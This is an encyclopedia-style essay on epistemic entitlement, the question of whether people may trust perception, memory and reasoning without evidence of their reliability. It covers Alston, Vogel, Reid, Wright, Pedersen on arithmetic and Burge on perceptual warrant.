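# Entitlement to Trust One's Own Reasoning Without Evidence of Its Reliability

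## The difficulty of checking one's own faculties

One of the oldest questions in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, is whether people may trust the abilities with which they form beliefs, such as perception, memory, introspection and reasoning. Nobody can inspect these abilities without using at least one of them. Theories of epistemic entitlement, which became prominent in the 1990s, hold that people may rely on such abilities without first having evidence that they work, so long as they have no reason to think otherwise. These theories differ considerably. Crispin Wright's, for instance, concerns what a person has to take for granted in order to inquire at all. Critics reply that such theories grant trust too easily, or that this kind of trust has no bearing on whether the resulting beliefs are true. Memory illustrates the practical difficulty behind the dispute.

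Suppose that a woman, Anna, wants to find out whether her memory is reliable. She could compare her recollections of last summer with her diary, but she would have to remember that the diary is hers and that she wrote it at the time, and she would need her eyesight to read it. She could ask her brother, but he would rely on his own memory, and Anna would rely on her recollection that he is usually right about such things. A psychologist could give her a list of words to learn and test her recall an hour later. This is a better test, and a bad result would be informative. But to be reassured by a good result, Anna must trust her eyes when she reads the mark. She must also assume that people who remember word lists well remember the rest of their past well, which people have learned from remembered experience. Even to think the question through, she has to remember the earlier steps of her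 reasoning.

Memory therefore looks like a basic faculty, meaning a way of forming beliefs that a thinker uses without relying on any more fundamental way. In *Epistemic Circularity*, the American philosopher William Alston (1986) proposed a sharper test for a similar idea. He counted a source of belief as basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to draw premises from that same source. In his sense, a reliable source tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally meet, so a faculty may be reliable even though it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon. Alston thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic, but he did not claim to have proved it. He left open that some argument from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted, might show that the senses are reliable without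 relying on them.

Anna wants warrant for her trust in her memory. Warrant is whatever makes it epistemically proper to accept a claim, and evidence is the familiar kind. Entitlement theorists and many of their critics disagree about whether there is any other kind.

### Asking for evidence at every step

Anna might accept nothing without evidence, including the evidence itself. She trusts her memory because of the diary, the diary because of her eyesight, and her eyesight because of something else. Her reasons may go on for ever, return to one she has already used, or stop at something for which she has no evidence. In *The Structure of Justification*, Ali Hasan discusses the difficulties that each outcome raises.

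A finite mind seems unable to go through an endless series of reasons. Defenders of such a series reply that a person need not have gone through all the reasons, as long as she would accept each one if she considered it. Hasan thinks there is a more serious worry. If one unsupported belief gives no reason to think that anything is true, it is hard to see how adding infinitely many more beliefs would. Alston adds that an endless series is hardly a serious possibility for faculties. Humans have only a few kinds, so anyone who keeps asking for evidence that each is reliable will soon return to one already used.

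A circular chain of reasons also fails to provide warrant if it makes a claim support itself. Coherentists answer that beliefs gain warrant together by fitting into a well-connected whole, rather than by passing it along a chain. Hasan worries that a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and still have no contact with the world.

The remaining option is to stop at a claim that is not supported by further claims. If that claim has nothing in its favour, the beliefs that depend on it seem to be unjustified too. Hasan gives the example of someone who believes that aliens have abducted everyone over six feet tall. He is over six feet tall, so he concludes that aliens have abducted him. The reasoning is valid, but it gives him no reason to accept the conclusion. Foundationalists therefore say that some beliefs have warrant that does not come from other beliefs, and they must explain where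 it comes from. Entitlement theories also start from a stopping point, and they hold that a claim may have a good standing that does not consist in evidence.

The problem of the criterion, an ancient puzzle, applies the same reasoning to faculties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes it as two demands: a person can know that a belief from some source is true only if she first knows that the source is reliable, and she can know that the source is reliable only if she first knows that some of its beliefs are true. If she accepts both demands, she cannot gain either kind of knowledge, because each requires her to have the other first.

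### The track-record argument

The obvious way to test a source of belief is to count how often it is right, and Alston's discussion centres on such a count. In an invented example, Anna looks at ten books on a shelf and judges the colour of each. To mark her answers she needs the real colours, so she looks at each book again. The first looks red, so she writes down that she judged it red and that it is red. She does the same with the other nine, gives herself ten out of ten, and concludes that her colour vision is reliable.

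Alston's argument has the same form but covers sense perception as a whole. Each premise states that someone formed a certain perceptual belief at a certain time, and whether the belief was true. Alston imagined that 97 per cent of the beliefs in a large sample turn out true, from which the argument concludes that sense perception is reliable. None of the premises is that perception is reliable, so the argument avoids what Alston called logical circularity, in which a conclusion serves as its own premise. It has a subtler fault that he called epistemic circularity, which is using a faculty to gather the evidence that the same faculty is reliable. Anna may never have put into words the thought that her eyes are reliable, but she assumes it in practice when she treats what she sees on the second look as the correct answer. If someone kept asking why she accepts the entries on her list, she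 would eventually have to say that she can trust her eyes.

Using instruments or other observers to check perception adds steps but still relies on perception. In Alston's example, someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second observer could confirm it, or a camera could film the garden all day, but somebody then has to look at the pictures. An instrument could analyse the pictures, but somebody has to read the instrument. The same problem affects the popular argument that perception must be reliable because people who rely on it make successful predictions and generally agree with one another. They rely on sight and hearing to find out that the predictions succeeded and that others agree.

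Suppose instead that Anna has a disorder that makes blue things look green to her, and that she doesn't know it. Five of the ten books are blue. She judges all five to be green, sees green again when she checks, and marks herself right. She records a score of ten, although her true score is five. Her procedure would catch a fault that made a book's colour look different each time, but it can't catch a consistent error. A fortune-teller could run the same test by consulting a crystal ball in the morning about whether it will rain, and again in the evening about whether it did. Ryan Sosna (2021) argues in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* that if a source may be used to confirm its own reliability without independent evidence, the crystal ball has as good a claim to be trusted as any other source.

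Alston thought that circularity alone need not stop Anna's argument from supporting its conclusion. Suppose that a person can have warrant for believing that a book is red simply because it looks red and she has no sufficient reason to think otherwise. Then Anna can have warrant for her premises before she has any for her conclusion, and the argument can pass that warrant on. Circularity does prevent her from persuading anyone who really doubts her eyes, since that person will reject her premises too. But the argument can support its conclusion only if her eyes are in fact reliable, and in 1993 Alston conceded, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing. If it is reliable, its record can show that it is. Anna's ten out of ten therefore does not help people who want to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

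### Vogel's petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 makes it harder to believe that the track-record argument's only fault is its failure to persuade sceptics. A driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but Michael Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells the case and stresses that she has no justification for believing either that it is reliable or that it isn't. One day she sees that the needle points to full and concludes from this that the tank is full. She puts the two beliefs together and notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She repeats this on many other days, at many other levels, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

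Roxanne seems to have learned nothing about her gauge, even though nobody in the story doubts it and she has nobody to persuade. Every entry in her record compares the gauge with itself. Titelbaum calls this kind of inquiry a no-lose investigation because it could only have come out in the gauge's favour. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and generalising from many instances are all reliable, so reliabilism appears to imply that she is justified in concluding that her gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of easy knowledge.

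Roxanne can check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, or by filling the tank at a pump and comparing the litres with the gauge's reading. Either check might show that the gauge is wrong. If Alston is right about basic faculties, there is no comparable check for perception or memory taken as a whole. This makes the gauge an uncomfortable example, because most people would say that Roxanne should have made a proper check before drawing her conclusion, but Anna could not follow the same advice about all her faculties.

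### Reid on reason and perception

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it arbitrary to use reason to check the senses and memory while exempting reason itself from checking. He imagines a sceptic who tells him to give up every belief that does not rest on reason. Reid asks why he should believe reason more than perception, when the two "came both out of the same shop". If their maker supplied one faulty faculty, there is no guarantee that the other is sound. Reid took the maker to be God, but a reader who thinks that natural selection produced both faculties can ask the same question.

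P. D. Magnus, in *Reid's Defense of Common Sense*, presents the argument as a choice among trusting all of one's natural faculties, none of them, or only some. A person who trusts none has no ground for believing or doubting anything. If she trusts only some, she needs a reason for the selection. The sceptic's usual reason for distrusting the senses is that they sometimes mislead. Reid answers that reasoning misleads as well, and that people correct mistakes of perception by looking more carefully, which reasoning cannot replace.

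The common origin of reason and perception is weak support for trusting them equally, since one workshop can make good clocks and bad locks. The stronger part of Reid's complaint is that anyone who ranks reason above perception has to defend the ranking, and any defence will itself use reason. Magnus points out, however, that the conclusion is conditional, since it holds only that if a person trusts her reason, she should trust her senses too. Magnus compares it to mathematical proofs that one set of axioms is consistent if another is. The argument does not apply to a sceptic who distrusts both faculties, and Reid allowed for such a person.

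Reid objected to using a faculty to establish its own reliability, which he compared to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Yet one of his own reasons for continuing to trust his senses was that, looking back over his life, he did not find that they had deceived him. This track record depends on his memory and his senses, so it assumes that they are reliable.

### Doubt about a faculty and doubt about one occasion

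So far Anna has lacked evidence that her eyes and memory are reliable, but she has had no reason to distrust them. In everyday life, something usually prompts doubt. Philosophers call information that removes warrant a defeater. A rebutting defeater shows that the belief is false, as when Anna thinks she left her keys at work and then finds them in her coat. An undercutting defeater shows that the source of the belief is untrustworthy. If Anna learns that the lamp over the bookshelf gives off green light, she loses her warrant for thinking that a book is green, although it may be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, Tyler Burge, one of the main entitlement theorists, allows for both kinds of defeater: reasons to doubt the belief itself and reasons to doubt that the faculty is working properly.

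The same entry describes someone who has evidence of having taken a mind-altering drug and who sees a bumble bee three feet long. In another case, a credible source warns a person that what looks like a computer screen is a well-made poster. Each doubt concerns perception on one occasion. The first person can wait for the drug to wear off and look again, and the second can walk up and touch the paper. Both checks rely on perception, but unlike Roxanne's, they could show that the first impression was wrong. They test one use of the faculty with other uses that are not in doubt.

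A general doubt about one's faculties covers every use of them, so no use is left that could check the others. The standard illustration is a brain in a vat, to which a computer feeds experiences exactly like those of an ordinary person. Looking again could not settle whether one is such a brain, because every look is open to the same doubt. Reid's principle that the natural faculties by which people distinguish truth from error "are not fallacious" answers this kind of doubt. The principle is perfectly general, as Patrick Rysiew observes, and would not help someone with a doubt about a particular case. Philosophers in the pragmatist tradition of Peirce and Dewey deny that general doubt needs an answer, because they think a belief needs justifying only when there is some special reason to question it. Alston agrees with them that nobody can justify all their beliefs at once by argument, but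 he thinks they overlook that a belief can have warrant even if nobody has argued for it.

Doubt about a single occasion is usually based on evidence, and general doubt, though often raised without any, can be too. Suppose that a neurologist tells Anna that her memory has been failing for years. She now has good evidence for doubting nearly everything she seems to remember. She cannot dispel this doubt by recalling how often her memory has been right, because the diagnosis has removed her warrant for those recollections too. She can consult her diary, her relatives and further tests, relying mostly on faculties that the diagnosis does not cover. If it also covered her eyesight and her reasoning, she would have no independent way to check, and it is unclear whether she could trust her own understanding of the diagnosis.

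## Wright: entitlement to trust what inquiry presupposes

Most people have had no diagnosis like Anna's. They have no particular reason to distrust their memory or eyes, but no independent evidence that these are reliable either. Crispin Wright argues that people in this position may still trust these faculties. He set out his theory in the first half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), a symposium with Martin Davies, and revised it ten years later in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*.

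### The gap in the sceptic's argument

Wright begins with what he calls cornerstones. A claim is a cornerstone for a region of thought if, without warrant for it, a person could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that region. The claim that a material world exists is a cornerstone for beliefs about hands and tables. For beliefs about last summer, one cornerstone is that the world did not begin this morning with false traces of a longer history. The sceptics Wright takes most seriously argue first that some claim is a cornerstone, and then that nobody has warrant for it. If both steps succeed, nobody has warrant for any belief in the region.

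Suppose the claim is that Anna is not dreaming. She could carry out a test, but a test supports its result only as far as she has reason to think she carried it out properly. Similarly, she has no better grounds for thinking her desk is 1.75 metres long than for thinking her tape measure is accurate. If she is dreaming, she only dreamt the test. So she would need warrant for thinking she is awake before the test could give her any.

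Wright finds a different pattern in David Hume's problem of induction. People generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones because they take nature to be regular, but their only evidence that nature is regular comes from generalising. Wright thinks sceptics can use the same pattern elsewhere. An experience of a hand is good evidence of a hand only if there is a material world that experience broadly reveals, yet it seems that people can establish that there is such a world only by inferring it from particular things such as hands.

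Wright concedes a great deal to both arguments, but he points out that they show at most that nobody can get evidence for the cornerstone. The sceptic's conclusion that nobody has warrant for it follows only if all warrant consists of evidence. Wright denies this, and he uses "entitlement" for a rational warrant that a person can have for a claim without any evidence, whether from experience or from pure reasoning, that it is true. If people are entitled to the cornerstones, their ordinary beliefs may still be warranted even if the sceptic is right about the evidence. Wright calls this damage limitation, and he expects it to disappoint anyone who hopes to catch the sceptic in a mistake about evidence.

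As Graham and Pedersen (2020) observe in their survey *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, "entitlement" so far only names a role, and Wright still has to show that something fills it.

### Trusting and acting on an assumption

Believing something without any evidence sounds irrational. Wright does not dispute this, but looks for another attitude that could be rational without evidence. He uses "acceptance" for a family of attitudes that guide thought and action much as belief does. The family includes belief, but also acting on an assumption and taking something for granted. A driver may act on the assumption that every other motorist is a dangerous fool, and a court has to take it for granted that a prisoner is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, whatever its members privately think.

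However, acting on an assumption is too weak for Wright's purpose. Suppose Anna sees snow blowing past her window in a gale but is undecided about whether her eyes and ears are working. She can still put on a coat to be safe, and she can work out what she ought to believe if they are working. But she can't rationally believe that it is snowing because of what she sees while leaving open whether what she sees is any guide to the weather. In the later paper, Wright describes someone who has come to doubt the markings on his only tape measure. He may use it anyway and treat the results as a working assumption, but he can't rationally be confident about the length of his table while staying open-minded about the tape.

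Wright concludes that entitlement must be entitlement to trust. Trust in his sense excludes doubt and open-mindedness but, unlike belief in the strict sense, needs little or no evidence. He doesn't object to people calling it belief, as long as they don't then demand evidence for it as a matter of course. Because trust excludes doubt, his arguments must show that it is rational for Anna to be confident in her eyes, not just that she has nothing to lose by using them.

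### Crusoe and strategic entitlement

Wright nevertheless introduces what he calls strategic entitlement with a case in which someone has nothing to lose. Robinson Crusoe is starving on his island and can find no animals or fish. The island has plenty of brightly coloured fruit, but he recognises none of it and has not seen the seabirds eat any. He has no reason to believe that the fruit is safe, but he knows that he will starve if he does not eat.

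| | The fruit is nourishing | The fruit is not nourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe eats it | He survives | He dies |
| Crusoe does not eat it | He dies | He dies |

Eating the fruit is a dominant strategy, meaning it turns out better than not eating it in at least one possible situation and no worse in any other. This depends on Wright's stipulation that Crusoe considers poisoning no worse than starvation. The reasoning does not make the fruit any more likely to be edible.

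According to Wright, a person is strategically entitled to accept a claim in a particular context if she has no sufficient reason to believe it untrue and if acting as if she had a justified belief in it is a dominant strategy for her purposes in that context. The entitlement is absolute if this holds in every context. Crusoe's lasts only while he is hungry and has nothing else to eat. Not every dominant choice brings an entitlement. A traveller who takes free flight insurance at the airport loses nothing and gains something if the plane crashes, but she does not thereby accept that it will crash, since she would then refuse to board.

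Wright took this form of reasoning from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who used it to defend induction. Reichenbach argued that generalising from experience is the best way to find regularities if nature has them, and that no method will do better if it does not. Wright mentions two weaknesses. Another method, such as reading tarot cards, may happen to succeed in some possible disorderly worlds. The argument also does not settle which regularity to expect. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the sample, but they lead to different predictions about the next emerald.

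Another problem is that someone could follow Reichenbach's advice to use induction and remain thoroughly pessimistic about it. In 2014, Wright answered this by comparing trust in induction with lack of trust, instead of comparing inductive practice with other practices. In a regular world, people who trust induction gain many true and useful beliefs. People who do not trust it gain few, or gain many by incoherently relying on a method they do not trust. In a haphazard world, both groups gain few. Nobody can simply decide to trust something, but Wright replies that he is asking whether the trust people already have is rational, and that it is subject to the same standards as if they could choose it.

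The comparison for a haphazard world leaves out the false beliefs that trusting induction would produce there. People who trust it will form a great many, and people who hold back will form fewer. If avoiding error has any value, trust is the worse option in that world and is no longer dominant. Nikolaj Jang Pedersen, Wright's former doctoral student, raises this difficulty for a related argument in *Entitlement in Mathematics* (2005).

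### Counting the books on a shelf

Wright's reply to the dreaming argument develops Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that anyone who tests something already presupposes something untested. Wright defines a cognitive project as a question and a procedure for answering it. Finding out today's weather by looking out of the window is one project, and finding it out from the forecast in yesterday's newspaper is another. A claim is a presupposition of a project if doubting it in advance would rationally commit a person to doubting the project's significance or competence.

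In 2014 he changed the name to "authenticity-condition", because it is disputed whether people really presuppose such things in everyday life. He also made explicit that the doubt must extend to the project whatever its result. Otherwise "there are 26 books" would be a presupposition of any count that came to 26, since a person who doubted it beforehand would distrust that count.

In Wright's example, he counts the books on a shelf in his office and gets 26. He has presupposed, without checking, that he counted correctly, that his senses and memory were working, and that no book stopped existing while he was looking at the others.

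Two further conditions turn a presupposition into an entitlement. The person must have no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue, and any attempt to justify it must involve further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without limit. For example, Wright presupposes that his memory retained the running total, and nothing suggests that it failed. He could count the books again or ask a colleague to count them, but either check, like Anna's checks on her memory, would rely on memory and the senses. A second count could still reveal a mistake, since it might come to 27. But each check has untested presuppositions of the same kind, and a person who thought she had to justify all of them first would never finish. Wright adds that the project must be worth the risk, which means that either people need to carry it out, or they may gain by trying and will be no worse off if they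 fail.

A sceptic may reply that the answer can be no better supported than the weakest of its presuppositions, and that nobody has earned any support for some of them. Wright suggests instead that the warrant a person gets from an inquiry is limited only by presuppositions about which she has some specific prior reason for misgiving. If the telephone rang when Wright had reached the fourteenth book, his warrant for the answer 26 is no stronger than his warrant for thinking that he started again in the right place. If nothing like that happened, the mere possibility of a lapse does not weaken his warrant for the answer. He compares inquiry to riding a bicycle, which always involves taking a risk on the steering and the road surface. His principle allows ordinary inquiry to start without endless preliminary checks. But much then depends on what counts as a sufficient reason for misgiving,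 which the definition leaves open.

Any inquiry in which Anna uses her senses presupposes that she is awake. She has no reason to think otherwise, and any test she made would presuppose it again. In the dreaming argument, the sceptic used this circularity to argue that she has no warrant for the presupposition, but in Wright's theory it helps her meet the conditions for having one. The same reasoning applies to the presupposition that her eyes and memory are working on a particular occasion, as long as she has no specific reason to think that they are failing.

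### The dice tipster and modal intuition

Wright's account gives a claim better standing when nobody can check it independently, which may seem dangerous. He tests his conditions on a tipster who tries to predict the winners at Newmarket racecourse by rolling a pair of dice for each horse and picking the highest scores. The tipster presupposes that this method has some power to find winners. There is every reason to doubt that, so the presupposition fails the condition about contrary reasons. It also fails the condition about further presuppositions, and Wright thinks this failure is more important. Anyone can compare the tips with the race results, and the eyesight and record-keeping needed for the comparison are more secure than the dice. If they weren't, a poor record would not discredit the dice, because there would be no reason to trust the comparison over them.

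The same reply works against someone who consults a crystal ball about tomorrow's rain. Graham and Pedersen describe this as the standard objection to Wright's view. They report his answer that people either already have plenty of evidence against the crystal ball or would find independent evidence for or against it if they looked. They add that philosophers can still construct cases that meet his conditions but in which granting entitlement seems too permissive.

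The difficult cases are methods that cannot be tested independently. One is modal intuition, the sense that something is possible or impossible, such as that no surface could be red and green all over at once. The philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as this one, although they have no spatial or temporal connection with it. Suppose someone claims a faculty of intuition that informs her about those worlds. Nobody can visit them to see whether she is right, and any attempt to check her reports would rely on the same faculty. As long as the reports are consistent, nobody has reason to think they are unreliable. She then seems entitled to Lewis's metaphysics without having argued for it.

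Wright answers by separating the faculty from theories about its subject matter. People may well turn out to be entitled to trust their basic judgements about what is possible, but that does not entitle them to any particular account of what makes those judgements true. He accepts that this kind of entitlement therefore does not extend to the existence of a material world. Every perceptual inquiry presupposes a material world, but unless the sceptic's argument has some other answer, someone who tries to justify that presupposition has no idea how to begin, so she does not set off on an endless series of checks. Anna is therefore entitled to trust her eyes only if she may already assume that there is a world for them to see. Strategic entitlement has the same limitation.

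It is also not clear that people can always separate a faculty from its subject matter. A medium who claims to sense the moods of the dead could hardly trust that sense while undecided whether the dead have moods. If she is not entitled to accept that her spirits exist, it is hard to see how she could be entitled to rely on her faculty. By the same reasoning, Anna would need some other warrant for accepting that a material world exists before she could rely on her eyes.

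### Entitlement of rational deliberation

Wright argues for entitlements of rational deliberation on the ground that people can leave most questions uninvestigated but cannot avoid deciding what to do. He calls a claim a general presupposition of rational deliberation if anyone can see, by reflection alone, that a person can reach a justified and correct decision only where the claim holds. A person is entitled to trust any such claim unless she has reason to think it fails in her situation.

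Suppose Anna is choosing between two jobs. She has to know her own wishes well enough to tell which of them matter to the choice. She also has to know what would happen if she took each job, for instance that she would see less of her brother if she moved to another city. Such predictions are correct only if the world has regularities that support them. Wright concludes that she is entitled to trust her knowledge of her wishes to this limited extent, and to trust that nature has enough discoverable regularities. She may rely on induction and inference to the best explanation because together they are the most reliable known way of discovering those regularities. Unlike Reichenbach, Wright does not have to show here that no rival method would do better if nature were irregular.

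The entitlement lapses when an agent has reason to think that such a presupposition fails. Wright says that she would then have to regard herself, "if only temporarily", as incapacitated from rational decision-making. Suppose Anna's doctor tells her that a new medicine distorts people's sense of what they want. She may need to decide about the job as urgently as before, but that need no longer entitles her to trust her sense of her own wishes. If she can, she should wait until the medicine wears off. The incapacity covers only the decisions that the doubt affects, so she may still be able to decide what to have for lunch.

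### Matter, wood spirits and gods

None of these arguments establishes an entitlement to trust that matter or other minds exist. Wright therefore sketches a further kind of entitlement, entitlement of substance, which would cover people's views about the most basic kinds of thing in the world. The idea comes from Kant and P. F. Strawson. A person can think of her experience as being of an independent world only if she thinks that some things exist where she is not perceiving them, which requires some idea of what those things are made of. Wright says this is only a promise of an argument.

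Even if he could complete it, the argument would show only that people need some conception of what the world contains. It would permit belief in matter without showing that matter is the right choice. Other people might replace matter with something else or add to it. Wright asks what would then prevent an entitlement to wood spirits, ectoplasm and gods. His requirement that trust be rational rules out some candidates, but he has no general answer. Ten years later, he still described telling entitlements apart from prejudices and fixed ideas as perhaps the greatest challenge his theory faces.

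### Having a warrant and claiming one

The later paper also discusses a dispute about what a person needs before experience can give her warrant. Suppose a wall looks red to Anna. Liberals say she can have warrant for believing it is red as long as she has no reason to doubt her eyes. Conservatives say she also needs prior warrant for trusting them. Wright thinks nobody could sensibly be a liberal or a conservative about every kind of belief, and that each side is right about something different.

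A small child who sees a red wall can have warrant for believing that it is red, although she has never thought about whether her eyes work and may not have the concepts to do so. This supports the liberals. But suppose Anna announces that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder, and a friend asks, "So you take it that your eyes are working properly today?" It would be strange for her to reply that she has no view and does not need one. If she wants to go on claiming warrant, she has to answer that they are working. The conservatives therefore seem to be right about claiming warrant. Wright compares this to claiming innocence in court, where a person has to be able to answer challenges. Someone with excellent eyes may have warrant and still be unable to defend her claim to it.

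Wright uses the idea of a right to bring the two together. A person can have a legal or moral right without knowing it, and that right can make her actions legitimate even if she could not explain why. Wright had already joked in 2004 that if people had to demonstrate their entitlements before enjoying them, nobody would yet have had many. If the entitlement to trust is like such a right, the child is entitled to trust her eyes without doing or knowing anything, and this meets the conservative demand for prior warrant. Anna has the same entitlement, and once she reflects on it she can also use it to explain why her confident answer to her friend is reasonable.

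This distinction also determines what he thinks a reply to scepticism should achieve. If reliable eyesight is enough for knowledge, then Anna may know a great deal, and no purely philosophical argument could show otherwise. But it would not follow that she may claim to know it, and Wright believes the sceptic's real threat is to her right to make that claim. His theory is meant to let people make such claims in good conscience. Critics reply that it offers only a practical reason for trust, or that beliefs resting on unearned trust must be less secure than knowledge.

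### Trusting arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is an unusually precise example of a system that cannot establish its own reliability. A theory is consistent if nobody could derive a contradiction from its axioms. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, mathematicians could prove in it that 2 + 2 = 5, and a proof in it would be no evidence that a statement is true.

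Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The same holds for any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Such a proof would not be reassuring, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, including the statement that it is consistent. Relying on the proof would be like asking a man whether he is honest, as in Reid's example. Mathematicians can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent using principles that go beyond it, but then they need a reason to trust those principles.

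Pedersen argues that people are entitled to trust that Peano arithmetic is consistent because this claim meets Wright's conditions. Proving theorems in the theory presupposes that it is consistent, since anyone who doubted this would have to doubt the point of proving them. Nobody has sufficient reason to think the theory inconsistent. And any proof of its consistency would use a theory whose consistency is no more secure, which would need a proof from another theory, and so on without end. Naive set theory, which allows a set for every condition that one can state, does not meet Wright's conditions, because Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in it from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

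Pedersen also considers a computer that prints lists of well-formed axioms. Nobody has yet proved anything interesting from one of these lists, so nobody has found anything wrong with it. If the list is strong enough to express arithmetic, it seems to meet Wright's conditions as well as Peano arithmetic does. Pedersen excludes such cases by requiring a theory to have a working history. This is sensible, because a lack of contrary evidence means little if nobody has looked for any. But a long history of use without contradiction looks like evidence that a theory is consistent. Pedersen can deny this only because he takes mathematical evidence to mean proof. If evidence can include more than proof, trust in arithmetic is a weaker example of trust without evidence than it first seemed.

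Pedersen also accepts that two people may have incompatible entitlements. His example is New Foundations, an alternative set theory that W. V. Quine published in 1937. It conflicts with the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept, but nobody had derived a contradiction from it when he wrote. He tentatively suggests that someone who takes it to be the correct set theory could be entitled to trust it, even if a defender of standard set theory could not.

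Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai (2021) use entitlement to extend mathematics as well as to defend it. In *Hypatia's silence*, they imagine a cautious mathematician, Hypatia, who is justified in accepting only a weak theory of arithmetic. They argue that she is entitled to add a reflection principle, which states that whatever her theory proves is true. She does not need an independent justification for it, because it only makes explicit the trust she already places in the theory. Yet it gives her a new result, that the theory is consistent, since a theory that proves only truths does not prove that 0 = 1. She now has a stronger theory, and she can add a reflection principle for that one too. By repeating the process, she can justify a substantial part of classical analysis, the theory behind calculus. In *On Reflection* (2021), Horsten likewise argues that a person can gain warranted belief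 in new mathematical principles in this way without justifying them.

Hypatia needs a notion of truth on which any sentence can be swapped for the statement that it is true. In classical logic this leads to a contradiction, because of sentences such as "This sentence is not true". Fischer and colleagues therefore give her a weaker logic for reasoning about truth and keep classical logic for arithmetic. They point out that Wright defends an entitlement to some basic rules of inference but does not say which of the many disputed rules it covers.

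Walter Dean objects to the idea that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its reflection principle, because some mathematicians have principled reasons for accepting one fixed system and nothing stronger. Fischer and colleagues reply that Hypatia may extend her theory but does not have to. The procedure is still only as reliable as the theory she starts with. If that theory proved something false, its reflection principle would be false too, and she might repeat the process many times without discovering the mistake.

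## Burge, Dretske and Peacocke: warrant that needs no reasons

Wright's conditions for entitlement do not require the trusted claim to be true, or even probable. Tyler Burge also uses the word "entitlement", but in his theory all warrant requires reliability. Wright is mainly concerned with a person's right to claim warrant when a sceptic challenges her, while Burge assumes that people have warranted beliefs about the world and tries to explain what their warrant consists in.

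### Warrant from a reliable competence

As Graham and Pedersen describe Burge's theory, the function of belief is truth, whatever the believer's own aims. A belief has warrant when it comes from the normal working of a competence, such as sight or memory, that is reliable in normal conditions. Suppose Anna sees a red apple on her table and believes it is there. Her eyes and brain are working as they should, and in ordinary surroundings such systems usually get the colour and shape of nearby things right. Her belief therefore has warrant, even if she knows nothing about how vision works.

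For Burge, normal conditions are those in which perceptual states acquired their content. He holds that what a perceptual state represents depends partly on a history of contact with the world, a view he calls anti-individualism. Anna can see things as round because she or her evolutionary ancestors regularly dealt with round things. Such a history does not guarantee reliability. In *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, Silins mentions Burge's example of a rabbit whose sense of danger must have been right some of the time to represent danger at all, but may still give mostly false alarms. Burge therefore adds reliability as a separate condition. When a perceptual state meets both conditions, the perceiver is entitled to rely on it in any environment, unless she has reason for doubt.

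Burge divides warrant into justification, which involves reasons, and entitlement, which does not. When he introduced the distinction in 1993, he said that a person must have access to the reasons in her justification, but need not have access to an entitlement or understand it. According to Majors (2015), in *What Entitlement Is*, "access" here meant only that she could consciously think the reason. Burge later concluded that some reasoning may take place in parts of the mind that nobody can consciously inspect. A listener, for instance, works out the grammar of a sentence without noticing, and this process may include real inferences. He wanted to count these as reasoning from reasons, so by 2013 he had dropped the access requirement. In his later formulation, a justification is a warrant that consists at least partly in having or using a reason, and an entitlement is a warrant that does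 not.

Albert Casullo argues that Burge's entitlement is Alston's view of justification under a new name, since Alston also thought that a person needs access to the ground of her belief but not to the fact that the ground is adequate. Majors replies that Casullo looks for a single ground, but Burge's account has several elements, including the perceptual state's history and reliability, and the perceiver doesn't need access to any of them.

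### Two arguments about perception

Burge's first argument that perceptual warrant is entitlement starts from what a reason is. A reason for a belief helps to explain why the belief is worth holding, as a premise does in an argument, and Burge thinks that only something with the structure of a statement can do this. Some statements are reasons for themselves. Anyone who understands that 2 + 2 = 4 can see that it is reasonable to accept it. Other beliefs get their support from inference. Anna's experience of the apple is neither self-evident nor a step in an inference. Burge compares the content of perception to a map, which can be accurate or inaccurate but cannot serve as a premise. If her experience is not a reason, and she has not reasoned from it to her belief, her warrant must be an entitlement.

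Many philosophers still call perceptions reasons. Declan Smithies argues that perception can give people knowledge of the world only if it makes their beliefs reasonable, and that it can make them reasonable only by supplying reasons. Burge answers that reasoning can have starting points that are not reasons. Once Anna believes that there is an apple on the table, she can use that belief as a premise, whatever warrants it.

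Part of this dispute is about the word "reason", since both sides can agree that Anna needs no further premise. But many of Burge's opponents also reject a consequence of his theory, which, as Silins points out, does not require perception to be conscious. Some people with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can respond to objects they have no experience of seeing. If someone's blindsight were reliable enough and her perceptual states had the right history, then on Burge's theory her beliefs could have as much warrant as Anna's. Philosophers who think Anna's belief is reasonable because of how things look to her will find this hard to accept.

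The second argument starts from children and animals. A two-year-old who sees a ball roll under the sofa seems to have a warranted belief but no reasons to offer for it. Burge says that a theory that requires her to have reasons "hyper-intellectualizes" perception. Silins notices that the argument leaves room for a third kind of warrant, which would require a person to know what experience she is having but not that it gives her warrant. He thinks this gap is easy to close, since young children and animals lack even this limited knowledge.

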